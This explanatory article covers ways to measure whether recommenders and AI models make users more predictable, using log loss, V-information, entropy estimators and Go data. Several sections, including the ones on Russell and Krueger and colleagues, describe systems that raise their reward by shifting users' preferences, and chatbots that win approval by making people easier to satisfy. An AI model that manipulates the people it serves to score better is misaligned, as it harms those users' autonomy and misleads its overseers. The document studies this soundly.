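# Measuring whether an AI system is making its users more predictable

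## Why suspect that an AI system makes its users more predictable?

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or products people see on social media, video sites and online shops, usually by predicting what each person will click on, watch or buy. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a recommender can raise its success rate in a way its designers didn't intend, by changing its users until their behaviour is easier to predict. A similar suspicion applies to AI assistants, which also learn from people's reactions. The suspicion is hard to test, because a system can also get better at predicting users who haven't changed.

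### Russell's argument

Russell considers algorithms that aim to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item the system presents. He writes that "the solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," rather than to present items the user already likes, as one would expect. Murray quotes the passage at length in *Algorithms That Change Us*.

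1. The system earns its reward from clicks.
2. What it presents can alter what users want later. (Russell takes this for granted in the passage.)
3. Some users are more predictable than others, and a system can feed a predictable user items that he or she will probably click on.
4. People with more extreme political views tend to be among the predictable ones. Russell adds that he finds it hard to imagine what die-hard centrists would reliably click on.
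5. An algorithm that learns from reward will therefore learn to move users towards the predictable states.

The third step relies on the system choosing which items to show, because it can then get more clicks from a user whose wants it can predict. Suppose a user wants one of ten topics each day, with no pattern. The system's best guess will be right one time in ten. If the user wants the same topic nine days out of ten, the best guess will be right nine times in ten. Predictability doesn't help when the user never clicks on anything, since even a perfect prediction then produces no clicks. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives less political reasons why some tastes are worth more to a system than others. More content may exist for them, or a stronger taste may produce more engagement.

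Russell has worded the claim differently at different times. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* says that algorithms make people "more predictable in their clicking behaviour". In an interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), he spoke of content that turns people into somebody "more susceptible to clicking". A user whose chance of clicking on a given item rises from 10 to 50 per cent has become more susceptible but also much harder to predict. Evidence that a platform has made people click more is therefore not enough to show that it has made them more predictable.

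### Predictors and their scores

A predictor of user behaviour is a statistical model that uses what is known about a person to estimate how likely they are to respond in a certain way to an option they might see next. It might give a 3 per cent chance that someone likes a post, or a 40 per cent chance that they finish a video. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes such predictions as the core of almost every social media feed, which roughly lists the available posts in order of predicted engagement. The social network X publishes code for its feed. According to its documentation, a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) estimates the probabilities of engagement with each post, and a weighted combination of these is the post's final score.

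The models rely mostly on past behaviour. According to *Ranking by engagement* (2023), the most important predictors are often the user's past rate of engagement with similar content and other users' rate of engagement with the item being ranked. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos.

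The simplest score for a predictor is accuracy, the share of its forecasts that turn out right, but it can be very misleading. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, users on most platforms engage with fewer than one in a hundred of the posts recommended to them, so a model that always predicted "no click" would be over 99 per cent accurate but useless for ranking a feed.

Log loss is more informative, because it takes account of how confident the model was. For each choice, one takes the probability that the model gave in advance to what then happened, and computes the negative base-2 logarithm. An outcome to which the model gave 50 per cent costs 1 bit; at 90 per cent the cost is 0.15 bits, and at 10 per cent it is 3.3. The log loss is the average of these costs, and lower is better. (Machine learning papers usually call it cross-entropy.)

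Neither score means much on the choices the model learned from, because a large model can partly memorize them. Evaluators therefore keep some choices out of training and test the model only on those. This addresses memorization, but the held-out choices still come from people who were using the system all along, so any effect the system has had on their choices is also present in the test data.

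The system also influences the people whose behaviour it predicts. When a recommender predicts that a user will probably click on a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes a click more likely. A chatbot usually doesn't make explicit predictions about its user, but developers commonly train chatbots on human ratings, which favours replies that people tend to approve of. Those replies then inform, persuade or reassure people whose later ratings may be used as training data. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, pointed out that a system can do well under human feedback by changing people's preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, raised the same possibility for any machine whose job is to serve human preferences.

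### Three ways to a better score

Suppose an app offers a woman two clips every evening, one about football and one about cooking. She picks football 60 per cent of the time, and a model that predicts her choices from this figure alone has a log loss of 0.97 bits per choice. This loss can fall in three ways.

The system may predict a user better because its model of her has improved. Suppose there is a match on half of all evenings, and she picks football 90% of the time on those evenings and 30% of the time on the others. A model that learns the fixture list reduces its uncertainty about her choice to 0.68 bits, even though her habits haven't changed.

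The system may also change the set of options it shows her. If it pairs the football clip with a lecture on tax law, she picks football 98 per cent of the time and the loss drops to 0.14 bits. She hasn't changed, so her choice becomes as hard to predict as before once the system offers the cooking clip again.

Or she may change. After a year with the app, she gets the original pair again and now picks football 95 per cent of the time, whether or not there is a match. The loss is 0.29 bits. Russell's claim is about this kind of change, and only to the extent that the app causes it, since people's tastes settle for many other reasons.

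Krueger and colleagues drew a simpler contrast, between making better predictions and changing the distribution of users so that predictions become easier to make. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, turned much the same contrast into an equation. Write Risk(θ, D) for the average loss of a model θ on data D, and D(θ) for the data that arise once θ is in use. If φ is the model that was running before, then

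Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term on the right measures how well the new model fits the data that arose under the old one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call an improvement in this term learning. The bracket measures what the model gains or loses by changing the data, which they call steering. The equation is true by definition, but it is too coarse for this purpose. Steering covers both the tax lecture and the altered woman, because the data can change when either the available options or a person's tastes change. The average score can also rise without any individual changing, if people who are hard to forecast leave the service.

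When an algorithm that keeps learning from its users does better, it may have learned about them, they may have changed, or it may have taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that these cases are difficult to tell apart from inside a running system.

### Steering without intent

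This feedback is generally called performative prediction. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed the theory in *Performative Prediction*. Unlike ordinary machine learning, it treats the data as dependent on the deployed model. Some performative forecasts are self-fulfilling, as when a bank rates a borrower as risky and charges more interest, which makes default more likely. Others are self-defeating, as when drivers crowd on to a road that an app has just shown as clear. So performativity alone does not imply that anyone becomes more predictable.

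Where forecasts do fulfil themselves, nobody needs to intend the result. An example from Perdomo and colleagues, a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast, shows how this works. Recast it as a group of people who either click or do not, and let the probability of a click be

1/2 + μ + εθ

where θ is how far the model's forecast lies above one half, μ is the group's own leaning and ε is the strength of its response to the forecast. Take μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25. With no model in use, 70 per cent click. A model that fits those data forecasts 70 per cent, so θ is 0.2, and its deployment lifts the true rate to 75 per cent. The engineers notice that the model has gone stale and retrain it. The new forecast of 75 per cent lifts the rate to 76.25, and the process settles near 76.7. At every round the model did nothing except fit the latest data, yet the log loss fell from 0.88 to 0.78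 bits.

A model chosen to account for its own influence would steer users further. Under the squared-error score that Perdomo and colleagues use, the best choice is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.4, which raises the click rate to 80 per cent. Plain retraining already produces most of this steering. The result depends on ε, which is unknown for real users.

Many real recommenders resemble the retrained coin model. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) notes that many assume users' tastes are fixed. One example is matrix factorization, a standard method that fills in a table of users' ratings from the entries it already has. Any effect such an algorithm has on its users is a side effect, because nothing in its design represents users as changeable.

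A system can also exploit its influence without planning to, as Krueger and colleagues showed in simulation. They built a toy news service in which seeing an article on a topic always raised a reader's interest in that topic, and in which readers became more or less loyal depending on how much the top article interested them. In one setup, a single recommender learned to predict clicks. In the other, 20 recommenders learned in parallel, and every ten steps the procedure replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. With this selection, accuracy rose faster, and readers' interests drifted faster and further. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, selection was associated with more drift only above about 60 per cent accuracy, which suggests that only fairly competent systems could exploit their influence on readers.

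The influence on readers was built into the simulation, so the results are not evidence about actual people. They do show that selecting the highest-scoring versions can favour those that change users, even when each version learns only from its immediate results. A company that runs several versions of a feed for some weeks and keeps the most engaging one is arguably doing something similar.

### The 2021 challenge

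In April 2021, Zach Freitas-Groff (zdgroff) posted *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell described, but was surprised by the claim that existing systems already did. He argued that making people more predictable is hard, so any gain from it would be hidden by noise and by the much larger gains from showing people what they already want to click on. He added in the comments that a feed can give someone prolonged exposure only by recommending a great many videos, and that the clicks on those videos should affect the reward far more than any later change in the viewer.

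This is a good objection to Russell's fifth step, because an algorithm cannot learn that shifting users is rewarded unless the reward stands out in its data. It is a weaker objection to the claim that users become more predictable. In the coin example, people drift because they respond to the forecast, and nothing has to detect a reward. Users could therefore be growing more predictable even if Freitas-Groff is right that no deployed system had learned to make them so.

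Commenters in the forum thread came close to drawing this distinction. One asked why intention should matter, given that training keeps whichever model minimizes the loss. Someone replied that a useful test would be to ask whether training would still select a model that served extreme political content if that content did not make people more predictable. They guessed that it would, because such content also gets immediate clicks.

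The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay attributes the low engagement rates to people being "just not that predictable", which seems to favour Freitas-Groff on how much noise there is. But people can engage rarely and still be predictable. If someone scrolls past 99 posts in 100, their response to each post is easy to forecast, with about 0.08 bits of uncertainty per post, though it is hard to say which post will be the exception. The essay also observes that recommenders are imprecise about individuals but accurate in the aggregate, so a shift too small to see in one person might still show up across millions.

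Freitas-Groff also argued that gaining new information is different from gaining a new preference. A viewer who discovers a YouTube channel will probably click on its next video, and is easier to predict in that respect, but may want the same things as before. One commenter thought this distinction was thin and asked which side of it a disagreement about abortion would fall on. A log of clicks doesn't show the distinction, because the entries look the same whether the viewer acquired a new taste or found somewhere to satisfy an old one.

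Little of the evidence Russell had asked for was available. He told the World Economic Forum in 2022 that social media companies held the relevant facts and outsiders could not get them, and that algorithms had learned to manipulate people "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built". In the same year Carroll and colleagues, with Russell as a co-author, wrote that how much undesirable and manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice "has yet to be measured". Even a full measurement of that influence would not show whether people had become more predictable, since a person's taste can move from one subject to another and stay just as hard to forecast.

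## What does it mean for a person to have become more predictable?

A claim that someone has become more predictable compares two scores for forecasts of their behaviour, one earlier and one later. Each score depends on who makes the forecast, what information they have, which behaviour they forecast, which options the person can choose from, and how far ahead the forecast reaches. The claim is incomplete until it specifies all five, because the same change in a person can improve one score and worsen another.

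### Five things to fix

Suppose a man plays one album every evening, either jazz or classical. Last year he picked jazz on 80 per cent of evenings, and each choice was independent of the one before. This year he alternates between the two. A model that only counts how often he picks each kind has a log loss of 0.72 bits per evening for last year and 1 bit for this year, so he has become less predictable to that model. A model that also uses the previous evening's choice has the same loss for last year but zero loss for this year, so he has become more predictable to it.

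How predictable a person is also depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose an office worker used to order the same lunch four days out of five, and now orders whatever dish the canteen's app lists first, which changes daily. A forecaster who has only his past orders will predict his lunch less accurately than before, while one who can see the app will rarely be wrong.

Whether a person has become more predictable can also depend on which behaviour is measured. A woman who used to open a video app at irregular times may start opening it at nine every evening and watching a wider range of videos. Her viewing times would then be easier to forecast, but her choice of videos would be harder to forecast.

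Whether a person has become more predictable can depend on the menu of options. Suppose a diner used to choose evenly between steak and vegetable curry, and always chose the curry over salad. She then gives up meat, and she has eaten so much curry that she now chooses the salad half the time. Her choice between steak and curry is now certain, but her choice between curry and salad has become a coin toss.

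Finally, suppose the man with the albums had switched to month-long phases, each equally likely to be jazz or classical. Tomorrow's album would be almost certain, but the album for an evening next year would be harder to guess than when he favoured jazz. The time span also matters for real purchases. *Limits of Predictability in Top-N Recommendation* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier analysis of electronic payments, which found that shoppers were less predictable in the short run and more predictable in the long run.

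Russell leaves most of these choices implicit in his argument. The predictor is the recommender, the information is its logs, and the behaviour is clicking. The menu is whatever the recommender shows, which is a problem because testing whether the user has changed requires a fixed menu.

### Patterns that only some models can find

The man's alternation and the effect of match days on the football viewer were already in their records, and a better model can find such patterns without any change in the person. A comparison over time therefore has to use the same class of models at the start and the end.

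*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) makes this dependence on the model precise. Its opening example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In Shannon's information theory, the standard mathematical account of information, the messages contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but an analyst who can't break the code learns nothing from them.

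Their solution is to measure information relative to a predictive family V, the set of models that the forecaster is able to use. Each model f takes some side information x, such as a person's history, and returns a probability for every possible outcome y. It may also receive no side information, written ∅. The family's conditional V-entropy is the lowest average log loss that its models can reach:

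H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

Here "inf" means the lowest value that the models attain or approach, and E is the average over cases. Predictive V-information is the amount by which the side information lowers this loss:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

For the man who alternates between albums, let X be the album he played the previous evening. Without X, every model has 1 bit of uncertainty about which album he will play next. Models that only count how often he plays each album still have 1 bit of uncertainty when given X, so X provides them no usable information. For models that can condition on the previous evening, X provides the full bit.

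Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging the family of functions never raises its V-entropy, and that their definitions become Shannon's when the family contains every possible function. With limited data, though, a very flexible family can fit chance patterns in the sample, and their bound on estimation error loosens as the family becomes more complex. This matters for individuals, whose records may be short.

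V-information also differs from Shannon's measure in that computation can create it. Decrypting a message adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it makes the message useful to the analyst. Similarly, if an engineer adds a column to the listening log showing whether yesterday's album was jazz, a very simple model can find the alternation. Data preparation is therefore part of the predictor and also has to stay the same.

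A person is predictable when their conditional V-entropy, H_V(Y | X), is low, so this is the quantity to track. High V-information is not enough to make someone predictable, nor is it necessary. If a man plays jazz every evening, his history provides no V-information, because a model can forecast him perfectly without it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls the single-case version of this measure pointwise V-information. It can be negative, as it would be if the man broke his pattern one evening and his history made the model's forecast worse.

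Some researchers use "predictability" for a property of the data alone. *Predictability of Complex Systems*, a review by Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), defines it as the upper limit of prediction accuracy, which helps researchers decide whether an algorithm is worth improving. For Russell's question, measuring predictability for a specified predictor is more useful, because a recommender can gain only from patterns its own models find.

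### Four other changes

A viewer used to choose cooking over football 70 per cent of the time and now chooses football over cooking 70 per cent of the time. Her preferences have changed, but she is no more predictable, because the uncertainty about her choice is still 0.88 bits.

People can become more alike, which researchers call homogenization, while each becomes harder to predict. Suppose ten friends each listen to only one genre, and each friend's genre is different. A forecaster who knows their genres can always predict which one a friend will play next. If a shared playlist then leads all ten friends to sample the ten genres evenly, their tastes become identical, but the forecaster is right only one time in ten.

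A viewer can also become more loyal to a service without her choice of films becoming easier to forecast. She may cancel two rival subscriptions and do all her watching in one app, which makes her return to that app easier to forecast, while her tastes stay as varied as ever.

A user can become more satisfied without becoming more predictable. A listener may enjoy a radio station more because it has started playing unfamiliar music, yet still skip songs as erratically as before.

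### Professional Go after superhuman programs

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. By the end of 2017 professionals could train with freely available programs stronger than any human. Programs are still stronger than human players. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that the world number one, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, but with a two-stone head start.

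The game is useful for studying predictability because archives record every move of major matches. Professionals are not allowed to use programs during a match, so a change in their moves reflects what they learned beforehand.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in their database, and scored a game as more novel the earlier this move came. Novelty declined for decades, as one would expect when the stock of known sequences keeps growing, but rose sharply after 2016–17.

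Part of this rise in novelty could come from players repeating sequences they had memorized from a program's games. But novelty also rose when Shin and colleagues counted only new moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It hardly changed when they added to the database 600,000 moves from games between programs, dated just before the programs appeared.

Players also came to agree with the programs more often. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) measured the share of moves that matched the first choice of the program Leela Zero, using the first 30 moves of 24,973 games played from 2015 to 2019. The share was flat until February 2017, when the first superhuman program came out, and then rose. It rose 3.1 percentage points more among players under 27 than among older ones. This estimate controls for fixed differences between players,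 so it does not simply reflect a change in who was playing.

Professionals departed from the record of human play earlier in the game and matched the program more often. They probably became less predictable to a forecaster who had only old human games, and more predictable to one who had the program. We can't be sure, because neither study computed a log loss. A model trained on old games might still give a high probability to the moves in a sequence it had never seen. The higher match rate is more direct evidence, because it is the accuracy of a forecaster who always predicts the program's first choice.

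How well a forecaster can predict players from human games also depends on how recent those games are. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) studied corner openings in Go, defined as the first eight alternating moves in a corner of the board. The four most common patterns accounted for 8 to 13 per cent of use before Go programs and as much as 37 per cent afterwards. One pattern went from almost no use to 18.7 per cent. The sum of the squared shares, a standard index of concentration, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, equivalent to a fall from 200 equally common patterns to 20. A forecaster with recent human games could therefore have predicted corner openings better than before, even without a program.

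This concentration is compatible with the rise in novelty. A corner pattern covers eight moves in one part of the board, whereas Shin and colleagues compared whole games from the first move. Players can combine familiar corners into a game that nobody has played. The concentration figures pool many players, so they are evidence of homogenization. If a professional used to repeat one favourite opening and now rotates among several of the program's openings, he would add to the concentration but become less predictable from his own past games.

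How predictable a player is to a program also varies within a game. Shin Jin-seo plays so much like a program that his nickname is "Shintelligence". In the second game of his July 2026 match against KataGo, he followed a standard sequence from the computer era for more than 50 moves without error, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. But at move 102 he split a large group of KataGo's stones and started a fight. He had said beforehand that he would avoid fighting, and by KataGo's calculations a fight lowered his chance of winning.

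Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026) reports a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk (Go) League in which one player's moves matched an AI's 37.5 per cent of the time. That figure means little by itself. In Shin and colleagues' data, which cover the first 60 moves of each game, about 40 per cent of all professional moves since 1950 matched the best move according to the Go program KataGo. Match rates are comparable only when they come from the same program and the same stage of the game.

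There is some evidence that the programs caused the players to change. Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, used South Korea's compulsory military service, which cut some male professionals off from the programs for 18 to 24 months. After programs that display their analysis became available, players with access made better moves by the program's own estimate of winning chances, and players without access did not. But this comparison measures the quality of moves, and a player can improve without becoming more predictable. If he improves by choosing moves that the program ranks almost as highly as its first choice, that first choice predicts him no better than before.

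### A working definition

Induced predictability can now be defined as a difference between two losses. Fix the family of models, the kind of information, the behaviour, the menu and the time span. Let Y₁ be the choices a person makes after using the AI system, and Y₀ the choices the same person would have made at the same date under the baseline, meaning without the system or with a specified alternative. X₁ and X₀ are the information available to the forecaster in each case. Then

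induced predictability = H_V(Y₀ | X₀) − H_V(Y₁ | X₁)

in bits per choice. A positive value means that the system has made the person more predictable, and a negative value means less. The menu has to be the same in both cases, and the system must not be helping or prompting the person at the moment of choice. Otherwise the difference could come from the situation and not from a change in the person.

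For the woman with the football and cooking clips, the loss of a model that used only her overall rate fell from 0.97 to 0.29 bits over a year with the app. Suppose that without the app she would have come to pick football 80 per cent of the time, which gives a loss of 0.72 bits. Her predictability to that model rose by 0.68 bits, of which 0.25 would have come anyway and the app induced the other 0.43. Induced predictability can also be positive when her score hasn't changed, if the app kept her tastes from broadening.

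By this definition, a Go program can make professionals more predictable even though it isn't rewarded for predicting their moves. The information X can include the system's own suggestions, as long as they are available for both sets of choices. Choi and colleagues got suggestions for earlier moves by running Leela Zero on games played before the program existed.

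## What can the entropy and diversity of choices show?

Induced predictability is a difference between two losses, and measuring a loss normally requires training a model. Researchers can estimate entropy without one, using only the record of a person's choices. They have used it to calculate limits on how well anyone could predict where people go, which websites they visit and what they buy. But the estimates also depend on how long the record is and how researchers categorize the choices, so a change in either can look like a change in the person.

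### Entropy and entropy rate

Suppose a person chooses among N kinds of item, and p₁ to p_N are the shares of their choices that go to each kind. The Shannon entropy of the choices, in bits, is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p_N log₂ p_N)

Entropy is zero for someone who always makes the same choice, and it reaches its maximum, log₂ N, for someone who spreads their choices evenly across N options. A listener who plays pop 40 per cent of the time, rock 30 per cent, jazz 20 per cent and folk 10 per cent has an entropy of 1.846 bits, against a maximum of 2 bits for four genres. A forecaster who knows only these shares can't get an average log loss below 1.846 bits.

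Entropy doesn't depend on the order of choices. Someone who rotates through topics A, B, C and D, one a day, has an entropy of 2 bits, the maximum for four topics, even though each day's topic can be predicted from the previous day's.

The entropy rate does take account of order. Write H(X₁, …, X_L) for the entropy of whole runs of L choices, with each distinct run counted as one outcome. The entropy rate is

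h = lim H(X₁, …, X_L) / L = lim H(X_L | X₁, …, X_{L−1}), as L grows without limit

The first expression is the average uncertainty per choice in a very long run, and the second is the uncertainty about the next choice once all the earlier ones are known. They are equal as long as the person's habits stay the same. In the rotation, the only possible pairs are AB, BC, CD and DA, so a pair carries 2 bits, or 1 bit per choice. There are also only four possible runs of ten choices, which gives 0.2 bits per choice, and the figure keeps shrinking towards zero as the runs get longer. *Revisiting entropy and entropy-related magnitudes of a symbolic sequence and their estimation* (Aragón-Pérez, Mesa-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) shows that for any sequence that repeats with period p, the entropy of a run stops growing at log₂ p, so the rate is zero. It also shows that the second expression approaches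 its limit faster than the first, which is useful when the record is short. In the rotation, the second expression is already zero at the second choice.

Most people's choices fall somewhere between a strict rotation and random selection. For example, a viewer might watch the same topic as last time with probability 0.7 and otherwise switch to one of three other topics at random. Over a year she watches all four topics equally often, so her entropy is 2 bits, but her entropy rate is 1.36 bits per choice.

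The entropy rate is the conditional V-entropy when the family V contains every possible model and the side information is all of the person's earlier choices. A recommender usually has other information too, such as the fixture list, the time of day or what other people are watching, so it may be able to predict someone whose entropy rate is high.

Both quantities also rely on the person's habits staying the same, which is a problem when researchers want to detect change. If a man plays only jazz in the first half of the year and only classical music in the second, the entropy of his choices over the whole year is 1 bit, although it is zero within each half. So researchers have to estimate entropy separately for each period and compare the results.

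### Estimating the rate from one record

Counting runs soon becomes impractical. With 20 categories there are 8,000 possible runs of three choices, more than most people's records could cover. One way out is to assume that only the last one or two choices matter and to estimate the probability of each transition. The more common way is to measure how well the record compresses, using an idea from Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv, whose methods underlie the ZIP file format. For a record of n choices, the Lempel-Ziv estimator works like this:

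1. Start at position i and find the longest run from there that already occurs, unbroken, somewhere before i.
2. Add one to the length of that run and call the result Λᵢ. It is the length of the shortest run from i that is new.
3. Do this for every position, and estimate the entropy rate as S = n log₂ n / (Λ₁ + Λ₂ + … + Λₙ).

Repetitive records contain long matches, which make the sum large and the estimate small. In eight days of the rotation, ABCDABCD, the first four positions have no match, so each Λ is 1. At the fifth position the whole remaining run ABCD has occurred before, so Λ is 5, and the last three values are 4, 3 and 2. The sum is 18 and the estimate is 8 × 3 / 18 = 1.33 bits, although the true rate is zero. The estimate falls to 0.37 bits after 64 days and 0.04 after 1,024 days, so a plot of it would make the person appear to become more predictable even though only the length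 of the record has changed.

Lempel-Ziv estimates of entropy rate can be too high or too low, depending on how regular the behavior is. In *Estimating the Entropy Rate of Finite Markov Chains with Application to Behavior Studies*, Vegetabile, Molet and colleagues (2017) simulated an individual with eight possible actions, whose next action depended only on the last. They simulated very regular, intermediate and nearly random behavior, and used records of 50 to 10,000 actions. The estimates were too high for the regular and intermediate behavior, but approached the true value as the records grew longer. For the nearly random behavior they were too low, and still were at 50,000 actions.

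Estimating the transition probabilities directly worked better in these simulations. Its estimate came close to the true value after about 250 actions for the regular version and about 1,000 for the nearly random one. But this method requires knowing how many previous actions the next one depends on. When the next action depended on the last two and the analysis allowed for only one, the estimate was too high no matter how long the record was. Vegetabile and colleagues recommend using both methods.

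### From entropy to a ceiling on accuracy

Because bits are hard to interpret, many researchers convert the entropy into a limit on accuracy, using a theorem called Fano's inequality. Suppose the best possible guess is right with probability P. The remaining uncertainty is greatest when the other N − 1 options are all equally likely, and in that case the entropy is

S = H(P) + (1 − P) log₂(N − 1)

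Here H(P) = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P) is the uncertainty about whether the best guess is right. The second term is the uncertainty about which of the other options comes up when it is wrong. The entropy of real choices can't exceed the sum of these two terms. Since the sum falls as P rises, setting it equal to the measured entropy and solving for P gives the highest accuracy compatible with that entropy. The 2025 review by Xu and colleagues shows that the argument also holds for whole sequences of choices, with the entropy rate as S.

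For the listener with shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, S is 1.846 bits. With N = 4, the ceiling on accuracy is 46 per cent, but the best guess, pop, is right only 40 per cent of the time. The ceiling is too high for this listener because it is the accuracy of the best guess for a different listener with the same entropy, who plays a favourite genre 46 per cent of the time and each of the other three 18 per cent of the time.

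The ceiling depends heavily on the number of options. Suppose the music service adds 36 genres, and the listener never plays any of them. His entropy is still 1.846 bits, but with N = 40 the ceiling rises to 0.79. The equation now describes someone who plays one genre 79 per cent of the time and spreads the rest evenly over the other 39. If researchers set N to the size of the catalogue, a growing catalogue can make users look more predictable even if their choices haven't changed.

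### Phone users and web users

The best-known ceiling on predictability comes from a 2010 study of mobile phone users, described in the review by Xu and colleagues. The researchers used three months of billing records for 50,000 people to track, hour by hour, which phone tower each person was nearest to. The records showed a location only when someone used the phone, so about 70 per cent of the hours were blank for a typical user. The researchers extrapolated to estimate what the entropy would be if the records were complete, and dropped the 5,000 people with the most gaps.

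For a typical user, the entropy rate was 0.8 bits per hour, which corresponds to a maximum prediction accuracy of 93 per cent. This limit was much the same for people who regularly travelled hundreds of kilometres as for people who stayed within ten. No predictor in the study reached it. Guessing that people were at their usual place for that hour of the week was right about 70 per cent of the time.

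Kulshrestha, Oliveira and colleagues, in *Web Routineness and Limits of Predictability* (2021), did the same for web browsing. They used data from October 2018 on 2,148 Germans who had installed tracking software on their desktop computers in return for a monthly reward. Together these people made about 9 million page visits to some 50,000 sites. The ceilings cover only the 1,455 people who moved from one site to another at least 100 times.

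The average ceiling of 85 per cent applies to predicting which site a person will be on in the next minute of browsing. People often stay on a site for several minutes, so the current site is often the right guess. When Kulshrestha and colleagues counted only moves to a different site, the ceiling fell to 59 or 69 per cent, depending on whether they included very short visits. The ceiling for movement drops similarly. According to Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility*, later researchers put the ceiling for a person's next different location at about 71 per cent.

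The predictability that comes from staying on the same site could mislead anyone looking for a recommender's effect. In the German data, people who spent more time browsing had higher next-minute ceilings, with a correlation of 0.40. Their total number of site visits made no difference, and those who visited more different sites had somewhat lower ceilings, with a correlation of −0.23. If a video site keeps a visitor for an hour instead of ten minutes, her next minute becomes easier to forecast, whether or not her taste in videos changes. That may be a real effect of the site, but Russell described a different one.

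Each study covers a single short period, so neither can show whether people were becoming more predictable. Both show that the order of people's choices matters a great deal for predicting them. Among the phone users, the ceiling on predictability based only on how often people visited each place was typically about 30 per cent.

### Ceilings that were too high or too low

Later researchers found that the phone study's method can set the ceiling on predictability too high or too low. One reason it can be too high is that the method sets N to the number of places a person visited in the whole period, though someone leaving home can reach only a few of them in one step. Smith, Wieser and colleagues (2014), in *A refined limit on the predictability of human mobility*, instead set N to the largest number of different places that a person ever went to directly from any single place. Using satellite-positioning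 data, they found a ceiling 11 to 24 per cent lower at a resolution of about 100 metres.

Mixing logarithm bases has the same effect. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2018), in *On Predictability of Time Series*, noticed that the phone study did not specify the base of the logarithm in the Lempel-Ziv formula. Some researchers who adopted the method used natural logarithms there and base 2 in the Fano equation, which makes the entropy about 30 per cent too small. In records of who met whom among 22 people at a Bucharest university, the mismatch raised the average ceiling from 0.39 to 0.63. If a research team corrected this mistake between two reports, the same people would appear to have become much less predictable.

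Other ceilings were too low, because actual models exceeded them. Kulkarni and colleagues trained recurrent neural networks, which retain information from earlier steps in a sequence, on location records from Lyon, the Lake Geneva region and Beijing.

| Data | People | Ceiling | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 100 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Lake Geneva | 185 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Beijing | 182 | 0.43 | 0.70 |

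Fano's inequality is a theorem, so no model can beat a ceiling calculated from the correct entropy. The error is most likely in the entropy estimates. Kulkarni and colleagues argue that Lempel-Ziv misses dependencies between distant points in a record, such as when a trip this week follows from one several weeks ago, and so makes people look more random than they are. They computed each ceiling for a whole dataset rather than for each person, which makes the comparison less exact, but the gaps are large.

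*Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (Han, Sun and Zheng, 2018) reports that neural networks predicted which road a driver would take next with 87.8 per cent accuracy, above the limit of about 82 per cent estimated with the compression method. The average trip in their data covered only 35 road segments, while a city can have tens of thousands, so the algorithm found few repeats and overestimated the entropy.

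These errors vary with the number of options, the length of the record and how far back the patterns reach, so they don't necessarily cancel out when one compares two dates. An app can change all three without making anyone's tastes easier to forecast.

### A limit without the catalogue

The Fano ceiling is hard to apply to recommenders because it isn't clear what N should be. It could be the number of items in the whole catalogue, the few hundred the system considers for a user, or the handful on the screen. In *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems*, Xu, Ding and Li (2026) used simulated users to demonstrate this problem. They enlarged the catalogue while adjusting the users' behaviour to keep the best achievable accuracy the same, but the Fano ceiling rose until it was far above that accuracy.

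They propose a lower limit that doesn't involve N. If the most likely item has probability p, no item is more likely than that, so every outcome costs a perfect forecaster at least −log₂ p bits. The average cost is the entropy S. It follows that S is at least −log₂ p, and therefore that

p ≥ 2^(−S)

The lower limit for the listener with four genres is 0.28, and it doesn't change when the service adds 36 genres he never plays. His actual figure is 0.40, between this limit and the Fano upper limit of 0.46.

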